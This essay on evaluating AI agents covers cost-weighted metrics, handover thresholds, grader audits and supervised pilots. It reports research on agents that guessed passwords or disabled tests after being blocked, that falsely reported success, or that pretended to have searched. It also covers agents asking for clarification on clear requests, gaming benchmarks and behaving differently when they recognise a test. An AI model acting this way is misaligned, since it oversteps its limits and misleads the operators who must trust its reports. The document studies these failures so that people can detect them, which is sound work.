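An obvious remedy is to tell the model how much worse an error is than handing over to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating" and counted how often two models made the better choice under that ratio. They also tested having the models reason more before answering.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
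|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone did not help either, which is unsurprising, since without the stated costs Qwen had no way to determine that the threshold was 75%. With reasoning alone, its predictions improved, but it escalated less. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they turned on reasoning in four models. All four answered more of the answerable questions correctly but also answered more of the unanswerable ones.

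The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation, covering cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three of the four kinds of decision. The trained model made the lower-cost choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which were not in the training.

This success depended on the hint. When the researchers removed it, the trained model made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. It still made the right choice in about 84% of cases overall, because at high cost ratios the same choice is right for a wide range of accuracies. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters most, it made the right choice in only 48% to 68% of cases. The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy.

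An operator may be able to tell the agent how often it is right on each type of request. For example, an airline that has checked its agent's past decisions could tell the agent that it handles 96% of baggage requests and 80% of group bookings correctly. But these averages would not help the agent distinguish an easy group booking from a hard one.

An agent can easily be made to hand over more often without weighing the costs. Moon tested 12 small open models on factual questions, with a stated threshold for answering. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. An operator who tested only one threshold might have mistaken the high abstention rate for caution about costly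 errors. An operator could detect the problem by varying the stated cost and checking whether the handovers change.

### Wrong beliefs and misapplied costs

A model can make the wrong choice because it misjudges the probability or because it misapplies the costs. To separate the two, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues first asked each model for a probability, such as the chance that a certain student would drop out, without mentioning any costs. They repeated the question five times and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts and the costs, and asked for a probability and a decision.

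Suppose the model first estimates a 60% chance that the student will drop out. If it lowers that estimate to 5% after being given the costs, it has made an error, because the costs are no evidence about the student. If it keeps the estimate at 60% but decides against support, it has misapplied the costs, because 60% is above the 9% threshold for offering support.

Six small models, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, made both errors. When they answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Their probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5–8% of decisions for three of the larger models.

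Contradictions fell for every model after it was trained to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. They fell less when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance decision. Models trained to answer without reasoning still misapplied the costs in 16% to 43% of those cases. Because the training used each model's own probabilities, it made decisions more consistent without making the probabilities more accurate, so a model that wrongly rates a student as safe will more consistently withhold support.

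In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. The model was supposed to identify what was missing and not decide. Untrained models that answered without reasoning recognised that information was missing in 11% to 43% of cases, and training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. This matters in practice because an operator's instructions often don't mention costs.

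Larger models seem better at weighing the consequences of each choice, but their defaults also vary. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studied emergency triage, prompted by an earlier test of ChatGPT Health. In that test, ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of emergency cases to hospital, along with about 10% of the other cases.

The new study tested GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, and several others, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. All were very good at ranking emergencies above other cases, with discrimination scores between 0.95 and 0.99. The three larger models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies without being told how bad each type of error was. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies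 without making more unnecessary referrals.

Much of ChatGPT Health's failure therefore probably came from its threshold rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The threshold does not explain all of it, because the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers also could not test the original product, whose instructions are not public.

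Larger models varied in how closely they followed the stated costs. GPT-5.4 came close to the requested ratios, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Alternatively, the operator can ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. This can work even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as riskier cases get higher ones and the operator has enough reviewed cases to find the right cutoff. The cutoff may not carry over to other work. Moon set one using questions from one collection and applied it to another, where at a threshold of 75% it did worse than offering the model the option to abstain.

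Evidence on whether models act on their stated confidence is mixed. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models a search tool and told them that it was reliable and that they should use it only when unsure. The models' use of the tool was only moderately related to their confidence, and better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent in acting on theirs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also found gaps between models' beliefs and decisions, but these were relatively small for the strongest models.

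### Asking for help during longer tasks

Most of these experiments involve a single choice between two options. During a long task, an agent can ask for help at many points, but it first has to notice that it needs it.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who supplied the missing detail if the question was specific enough.

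With full information, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both solved 86.0% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing details, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5.3% and GPT-5.4 solved 17.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but its score still fell from 90.7% to 39.3%.

Agents ask for missing details more often than these drops suggest. Claude obtained 61% of the missing details, but an agent needs all of them to pass. If four details were missing and Claude had an independent 61% chance of obtaining each, it would get all four in only about 14% of attempts. Only 54% of Claude's questions addressed a real gap.

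Some agents ask for clarification far too often. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied models that did so on 82% to 93% of requests that were already clear. In four of the five model families, the models' internal activity indicated that they had detected that the request was clear, so better detection of ambiguity would not stop these models from asking.

Agents may also fail to hand over after finding evidence that they are stuck. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software bugs to fix but blocked the work, for example by making the files read-only. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents found enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests, always after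 finding evidence that they were blocked.

Giving agents a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that hit the limit to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests after the evidence was clear fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The agents could already end a run by reporting unverified work, so the improvement did not come just from letting them stop. The tool had a small downside, since in ten runs an agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared if it had kept trying. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

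A handover can also leave the person with extra work. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra judged that 74% of the reports contained enough information to act on. Most of the others did not fully explain what the agent had already done or checked, so a person would have to find out. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own reports highest, although it could not see which model had written them.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) points out that an agent may also correct its own mistake if nobody interrupts it. The handover rule treats each decision as final, so it overstates the value of a handover when the agent can easily undo an error.

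### When the reviewer is wrong or busy

The basic rule assumes that a person always gets the answer right, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju build this assumption into their test. The assumption is reasonable when the model predicts whether a lender would approve a loan. It is less reasonable when the model predicts whether a hotel guest will cancel, because an employee who takes over the case can't know that either.

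Suppose the reviewer is wrong with probability e. A handover then costs c + e × w on average, and acting is cheaper when

p > 1 − c/w − e.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker model can pass programming tasks to a stronger one. The stronger model solved 80.9% of the tasks and the weaker one 62.3%. If the stronger model failed the tasks it took over at its overall rate of 19.1%, the threshold would fall from 75% to about 56% for w = 4c, and from 98% to about 79% for w = 50c. The threshold could fall further, because the tasks handed over are probably harder than average.

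Whether a handover is worthwhile also depends on the reviewer's workload. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers several agents that send their questions to the same person. One agent might need to know which time zone a sales report should use, while another asks whether customers can combine two discounts. Answering one question delays the other, so the best time to ask depends on what all the agents need, not only on how unsure each one is. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, since it can continue while it waits.

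The restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its agents' escalation thresholds when it is short of staff. This is consistent with the handover rule. If a wrong action costs $20 and a longer queue raises the cost of a handover from $5 to $10, the confidence an agent needs to act alone falls from 75% to 50%. If the error costs $250, it falls only from 98% to 96%, so agents should still hand over nearly all the same high-stakes decisions when staff are busy.

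## How to check a metric against the errors an operator accepts

Before deploying an agent, an operator can check in six steps whether a benchmark score fails to reflect the errors they care about. The first two steps need only a description of the metric and some arithmetic, the next three need test runs, and the last needs real requests. If an early step shows that the metric does not account for a serious error, the operator can add a count of that error or choose another metric before starting the later steps.

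### 1. List the errors, then price or limit each kind

The list of errors has to come from the operator's own work, because the benchmark's grader may not check for every error that matters there. When the shop tried two agents on 1,000 refund requests, Agent A made 70 needless handovers and 10 wrong refunds, while Agent B made 50 wrong refunds and no handovers. The shop might also list disclosing one customer's address to another, even if neither agent did so in the test.

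*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), short for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, proposes a way to organise such a list. It starts with a *deployment profile*, which records the requests the system will receive, the computing budget, the longest acceptable delay, the limits on exposing private data, the tolerated probability of each critical error and the people available to review the work. A shop and a hospital using the same model could have very different profiles.

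Some errors have a price that the operator can defend, such as wasted staff time. Others can only be ranked by severity, such as a serious clinical mistake. Only the priced errors enter the system's average net value per request:

net value = U − λ × (C + Σ p_k × L_k)

Here U is the value of correctly completed work, and C is the cost of running the system, retrying failed attempts and having people review the results. For each kind of priced error k, p_k is its probability and L_k is the damage it does. The factor λ converts costs into units of value and equals 1 if both are in dollars.

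Every error without a price gets a *hard limit*, which is a maximum frequency. The operator can also set hard limits for priced errors. A system that exceeds any hard limit is rejected, however high its net value. Abbas and colleagues keep severity scores out of the sum because adding them to dollar amounts gives a total with no meaningful unit. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) also records risk separately from money and computing, since deleting data takes very little computing but can do great harm.

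Suppose the shop puts the cost of a needless handover at $5 and that of a wrong refund at $200. The errors then cost

A: 70 × $5 + 10 × $200 = $2,350

B: 50 × $200 = $10,000

B has the higher success rate, 95% against 92%, but its errors cost more than four times as much. If h is the cost of a handover and w the cost of a wrong refund, B is cheaper only when

50w < 70h + 10w, or w < 1.75h.

If a handover costs $5, B is the better choice only if a wrong refund costs less than $8.75. But B exceeds the shop's hard limit of 20 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests, so the shop can't use it whatever a wrong refund costs.

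The shop should also compare both agents with having no agent. If staff always decide correctly and each request takes $5 of their time, settling all 1,000 costs $5,000. A costs less than that, before counting the cost of running it, while B costs twice as much.

Comparing systems by their cost per correct answer can favour a system that does very little. In an example from Abbas and colleagues, one system completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request and another completes 90% at $0.10. The first costs $0.05 per correct answer and the second about $0.11. But if each correct answer is worth $1, the first has a net value of $0.19 per request and the second $0.80.

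RADE is a conceptual proposal, and the paper does not test whether operators who use it choose better systems. Its results are only as good as the prices and limits people enter into the formula.

### 2. Work out the tolerance that the metric implies

If you choose an agent by its success rate, you implicitly assume that a wrong refund costs the same as a needless handover. B would be the better choice if that were true, but it is a bad choice for the shop, where a wrong refund costs as much as 40 handovers.

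METR's time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it implies a tolerance for a 50% failure rate at that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by fitting a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so even within the kind of work METR tests, it fails about half the tasks of that length.

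One of the measure's main creators warns in a METR (2026) note on its limits that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate all tasks shorter than X hours. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are costly and hard to spot.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. METR's curve has the form

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

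where t is the task length, T is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. These two points give b ≈ 0.86, and the curve then reaches 98% at about six and a half minutes. Nobody should rely on that figure, since METR's data cannot establish such high success rates, but it shows how little a 10-hour horizon says about work that needs 98%.

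Tasks of similar length also differ in how reliably an agent completes them. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could identify the first group in advance might safely delegate those tasks, but the horizon does not help identify them.

**Net benefit.** Medical researchers have long had a way to compare tests with explicit prices. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced it to include the consequences of decisions, which measures of accuracy leave out. The formula for net benefit is

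net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

where TP is the number of true positives (patients with the disease whom the test flags), FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The threshold p_t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would intervene.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy for prostate cancer. Of the men in question, 10% have a high-grade cancer. A hypothetical test flags 40% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A doctor who would take a biopsy at a risk of 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy cancels one ninth of a detected cancer. For 1,000 men, these figures give:

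| Strategy | Accuracy | Net benefit, threshold 10% | Net benefit, threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy the men whom the test flags | 85% | 30 | 35 |
| Biopsy everybody | 10% | 0 | 53 |

"Biopsy nobody" ranks first on accuracy, although it misses every cancer. With a threshold of 10%, using the test is best. A doctor who is more worried about missing a cancer, and so has a threshold of 5%, does best to skip the test and biopsy everyone.

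The same formula works for the refund agents if a correct decision without staff counts as a true positive and a wrong refund as a false positive. At $5 and $200, the handover rule gives a threshold of 1 − 5/200 = 97.5%, so one wrong refund cancels 0.975/0.025 = 39 correct decisions. For the 1,000 requests, the results are

A: 920 − 39 × 10 = 530

B: 950 − 39 × 50 = −1,000

Each unit is one staff decision saved, worth $5. Compared with leaving everything to staff, A saves $2,650 and B loses $5,000, which matches the costs in step 1.

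### 3. Give the grader runs with known verdicts

An evaluator can test a grader in the same way as an agent, by giving it cases to which the answer is already known. For the refund benchmark, a person could write these runs by hand:

| Planted run | Correct verdict | Likely problem if the grader disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the reference solution | Pass | The task is broken or the answer key is wrong |
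| The agent does nothing when the customer is owed a refund | Fail | The grader does not check that the refund exists |
| The agent does nothing when the request is against the rules | Fail, if the customer needs an explanation | The grader checks only that the data have not changed |
| The agent issues the right refund and also cancels another order | Fail | The grader checks only the expected change |
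| The agent lists every possible refund amount in its message | Fail | The grader searches for the right number anywhere in the text |
| The agent pays the right refund in two parts, which the policy allows | Pass | The answer key accepts only one of several valid results |

An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, which shows how much such a test can reveal. A run that cancels another order and still passes is a harmful pass. Each operator should write at least one harmful pass for every serious error on its list, since a general-purpose benchmark may not test for that error.

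Several of these cases come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues compiled while auditing agent benchmarks. Its 43 items cover the tasks, the grading and what benchmark builders should report. One item recommends an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. Others require evaluators to clear data from earlier runs and prevent the agent from accessing the answers. Evaluators should also investigate strange patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

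If the grader is a language model, it needs to be tested too. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, describes a task on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena where the correct answer was 63 minutes. An agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and the grader marked it correct. The checklist calls for evidence that the grader's verdicts are accurate, match those of people, and stay the same when it grades the same answer again.

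When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Papers on newer benchmarks report their results on the checklist. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a separate agent calculates the scores, so that the agent under test cannot supply its own grading code. The paper also notes that it has no results from human researchers for comparison.

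Language models can do part of this audit. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which has a model compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment to find contradictions. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, but BenchGuard still found 12 defects that the benchmark's builders later confirmed. In one case, the instructions named one data file while the reference solution used another. In another, the agent had to write drugs as chemical formulas in a text notation called SMILES, but the grader searched for their ordinary names.

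In another test, experts had separately reviewed 50 bioinformatics tasks and revised 17 of them, fixing 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of the 24. The whole audit cost less than $15. People still have to review the findings, because the study could not establish how many of the other problems the models reported were false alarms.

BenchGuard does not cover agents whose actions have irreversible real-world effects, such as buying things or sending emails. And because it checks for contradictions within a benchmark, it has nothing to find if neither the instructions nor the grader mentions disclosing addresses, so the shop has to add that check itself.

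### 4. Have the operator judge a blinded sample

This step can follow the example of METR's study with maintainers. The people who would have to accept the work judge a sample of it by their usual standards, without knowing which agent produced it or how the grader marked it. For each attempt they reject, they should also record what is wrong and how serious it is, because the operator needs an error profile as well as a second success rate.

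The sample must include attempts that the grader marked as failed. Otherwise, the operator can find bad work that passed but not good work that failed. Because most attempts by a good agent pass, a simple random sample may contain very few failures. It is better to draw a fixed number of passed and failed attempts, then weight the results by each group's share of all attempts.

Suppose the grader passes 90% of Agent C's attempts and 80% of Agent D's. The operator judges 100 passes and 100 failures from each:

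| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Passes the operator accepts | 85 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Failures the operator accepts | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Estimated share of acceptable work | 77.5% | 83.6% |

For C, the last row is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10% = 77.5%. D now leads by 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.6, so the operator should judge more attempts before relying on that lead. If the ranking does reverse, the metric is unsuitable for choosing between these agents. If the estimates are lower than the success rates but in the same order, the operator can still use the metric to choose an agent, but not to forecast how much of its work will be acceptable.

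### 5. Read the logs

A finished refund can look right even if the agent first tried to issue it to the wrong customer. To find such errors, someone has to read the log, which records the agent's instructions, actions and results. Kirgis and colleagues argue that no agent evaluation is credible without log reading. They recommend deciding its purpose in advance, because that determines which mistakes matter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes the same recommendation and uses logs from 40 cybersecurity challenges to check whether an evaluation worked as intended.

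If an operator wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database, the search should flag every log that might show a deletion. There will be few hits and a person can check them all, so false alarms do little harm, while a missed deletion could be disastrous. Estimating how often an error happens is harder, because both false alarms and missed cases distort the result. Suppose a language model flags 50 of 1,000 logs for a broken rule. People read all 50 and confirm 40. They also read 100 of the 950 unflagged logs and find two more violations, which suggests about 19 among all 950. The best estimate of the total is then about 59 violations, which is higher than both the number flagged and the number confirmed.

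The people who check the model's judgements should use logs that were not used to write the model's instructions. The logs must also be complete, because a reader needs to see what the agent was told to know whether it broke a rule.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the airline half of τ-bench with 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. They then used language models to judge from the logs whether each result should have passed, and checked every task by hand. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks, including many that Cuadron and colleagues had already reported.

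Removing these 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. They made up half of the benchmark, so the agents must have averaged only about 1.6% on them. The faulty tasks lowered the score without measuring much about the agents.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for an exception to the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs show that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The comparison covers few tasks and two old models, but an airline should expect customers to try this and would want to count these errors separately.

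The models that read the logs can also be wrong, which is one objection to log analysis. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that even an imperfect reading reveals things that outcomes cannot. This is probably true for clear events such as an unauthorised refund, but it is less convincing for subtle ones. In Advani's study, model judges were poor at detecting false reports of success, partly because the agents sounded confident, so the human check is essential.

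### 6. Compare the predicted error rates with a supervised pilot

The earlier steps produce a forecast of how often the agent will make each kind of error. The operator can test this forecast in a pilot where the agent handles real requests but a person approves each action before it takes effect.

Suppose the shop's tests predict 10 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests for Agent A. The shop should then expect about five in a pilot with 500 requests. If reviewers find 12, the predicted rate is probably too low, because a true rate of 1% would produce 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The shop would then need to find out how the real requests differ from the test requests.

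Reviewers also miss errors. Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that people, including experts, rely too much on automated suggestions. The shop could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and blocking them from taking effect.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of this kind on ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted how often these replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers repeated the counts on real traffic.

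For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct 54% of the time on the same kinds. The predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

That correlation overstates how good the forecasts were. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the new method was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was better for 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 that did not.

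The largest error was in the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

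An operator can copy the method by replaying its own past requests, which are likely to resemble future ones more closely than a public benchmark does. Replayed requests are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary benchmark runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its error rates will be lower on benchmarks than in use.

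Replaying is harder for agents than for chatbots, because a new agent may make a tool call that the old one never made. Letting it act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' replies and gave it access to the original code and records of past tool calls. A model that tried to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. This suggests the simulation was realistic, at least for OpenAI's own coding work, but it does not show that the predicted error rates will be right elsewhere.

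The operator has to repeat the check after an update to the model, the tools or the instructions, because the update can change the error profile. Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring *behavioural drift*, the share of stored requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome. Suppose the old and new versions each hand over 70 of 1,000 requests, but only 50 of those requests are the same. The handover rate has not changed, but 40 requests have a different outcome, so the drift is 4% and someone should look at those requests. Drift does not reveal a refund that has changed from $50 to $500, because both versions issued a refund, so the operator also needs to check the amounts.

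Error rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that many rates varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. It is sensible to check the rates occasionally even when nothing seems to have changed.

### How many trials a hard limit needs

Suppose the shop sets a hard limit on disclosing customers' addresses: it must happen in fewer than 0.1% of requests. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no disclosure in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the shop needs enough clean trials to make that chance at most 5%:

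0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So it needs about 3,000 trials without a single disclosure. The general rule is to divide 3 by the limit:

| Limit to establish | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If one disclosure occurs, the shop needs about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same limit. If the detection method misses half of all disclosures, the shop needs about 6,000 trials with none detected, instead of 3,000. Ordinary tests are large enough for more common errors. Agent A made 10 wrong refunds in 1,000 requests, so its true rate is below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, which is within the shop's limit of 2%.

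The trials must be independent. Running 300 requests ten times each does not give 3,000 independent trials, because an agent that handles a request safely once will often do so again. The test requests must also resemble the real ones, or the limit on the error rate applies only to the kind of requests in the test.

Suppose 10% of the shop's real requests concern gifts, and the agent reveals the buyer's address to the recipient in 1% of these and in no other requests. The overall rate is then 0.1%, which exceeds the limit. A representative test of 3,000 requests contains 300 about gifts and has only a 5% chance of showing no leaks (0.99³⁰⁰). If only 1% of the test requests concern gifts, there are 30 of them, and the chance of seeing no leaks is 74%. If the test contains no gift requests, the agent will pass no matter how many trials the shop runs.

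The same is true of time horizons, according to METR's note. To measure the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, evaluators would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, or they could miss the type of task that the agent fails. They would also need far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty, because if 2% were impossible, even a perfect agent would never appear to reach 99%.

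An operator that cannot afford enough trials can instead withdraw the agent's access to customers' addresses, which makes the error impossible.

### What if people disagree about the costs?

The finance department may think a wrong refund costs $20, while the head of customer service says $200. They do not have to agree on a figure if both figures lead to the same choice:

| Cost of a wrong refund | Agent A | Agent B | Staff only |
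|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $400 | $250 | $5,000 |
| $20 | $550 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $200 | $2,350 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $600 | $6,350 | $30,000 | $5,000 |

A is the cheapest option whenever a wrong refund costs between $8.75 and $465. Vickers and colleagues recommend the same approach in medicine, where a test is worth using if it has the highest net benefit across the range of preferences that doctors could reasonably hold. If the best choice changes within the disputed range, somebody has to settle the disagreement. Using the success rate instead would not avoid the problem, because it assumes that all failures cost the same.

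The dispute may be partly about what to count. Abbas and colleagues argue that a mistaken refund should not count at face value, because the money is transferred to the customer rather than lost. If $180 of the $200 is a transfer and the other $20 is wasted work, the second row of the table applies, and A is still the better choice. A shop that considers only its own accounts would use the full $200.

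### What if the operator accepts harm to other people?

If an agent wrongly refuses an $80 refund, the customer loses $80, but the shop's accounts show a saving. A shop that weights errors by what they cost the shop will therefore prefer an agent that refuses too often. The step-by-step check would then show that the metric matches what the shop wants, even though customers lose money.

Abbas and colleagues therefore want the weight given to an error to reflect the harm to everyone it affects. Where an error harms people who never accepted the risk, they prefer a hard limit on such errors to a weight. They also argue that operators should not set the limits and weights alone, since looser limits and lower weights make more systems look acceptable. Regulators, independent auditors or the people at risk could help set them, and the operator should at least publish them with its reasons.

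Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, say that organisations that deploy agents know best which risks matter and what tolerances are acceptable. They are right that a benchmark builder cannot know which errors matter most to a particular airline, but knowing its business does not entitle the airline to decide how much harm its passengers should bear. A reasonable division is for the operator to decide how heavily to weigh errors whose losses it bears itself, and for outsiders to have a say in the limits on the rest.

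An average error rate also doesn't show which customers the errors affect. If Agent A's 10 wrong refunds in 1,000 requests all affected the 50 customers who wrote in Spanish, one in five of those customers would get a wrong refund, even though the overall rate is 1%. Abbas and colleagues want each limit to hold separately for every affected group. This is fairer, but it requires far more testing. To establish a limit of 0.1% for each of ten groups, an operator would need about 30,000 error-free trials in total.

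### Does a tailored metric invite gaming and prevent comparison?

An agent's supplier could tune it to the operator's metric without making it better at the work. The operator can make this harder by keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly. Blinded human judgements help too, because they do not depend on a fixed set of checks.

Shared public metrics have the same weakness on a larger scale. According to METR's note, developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the task set behind the time horizon included only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for leading models at the time, and most of those 14 were of types developers were already training for. Solving one or two more would have raised a model's horizon considerably. The essay contains no accusation that anyone did this on purpose, but a developer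 has much more to gain from a well-known public score than from one shop's private test.

A better objection is that if every operator weights errors differently, nobody can say which agent is ahead in general, and researchers cannot track progress. Public benchmarks remain useful for comparing agents and tracking progress, though their scores are less stable than they appear. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although the models had not changed.

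Benchmark builders could keep results comparable by publishing how many errors of each kind an agent made, along with the success rate. Each operator could then apply its own prices and limits to the same counts. Abbas and colleagues' minimum list of what evaluators should report includes error counts by severity and the amount of human review the system needed. A shop that has the counts for Agents A and B needs only the multiplication in step 1 to choose between them, but it cannot work out those counts from scores of 92% and 95%.
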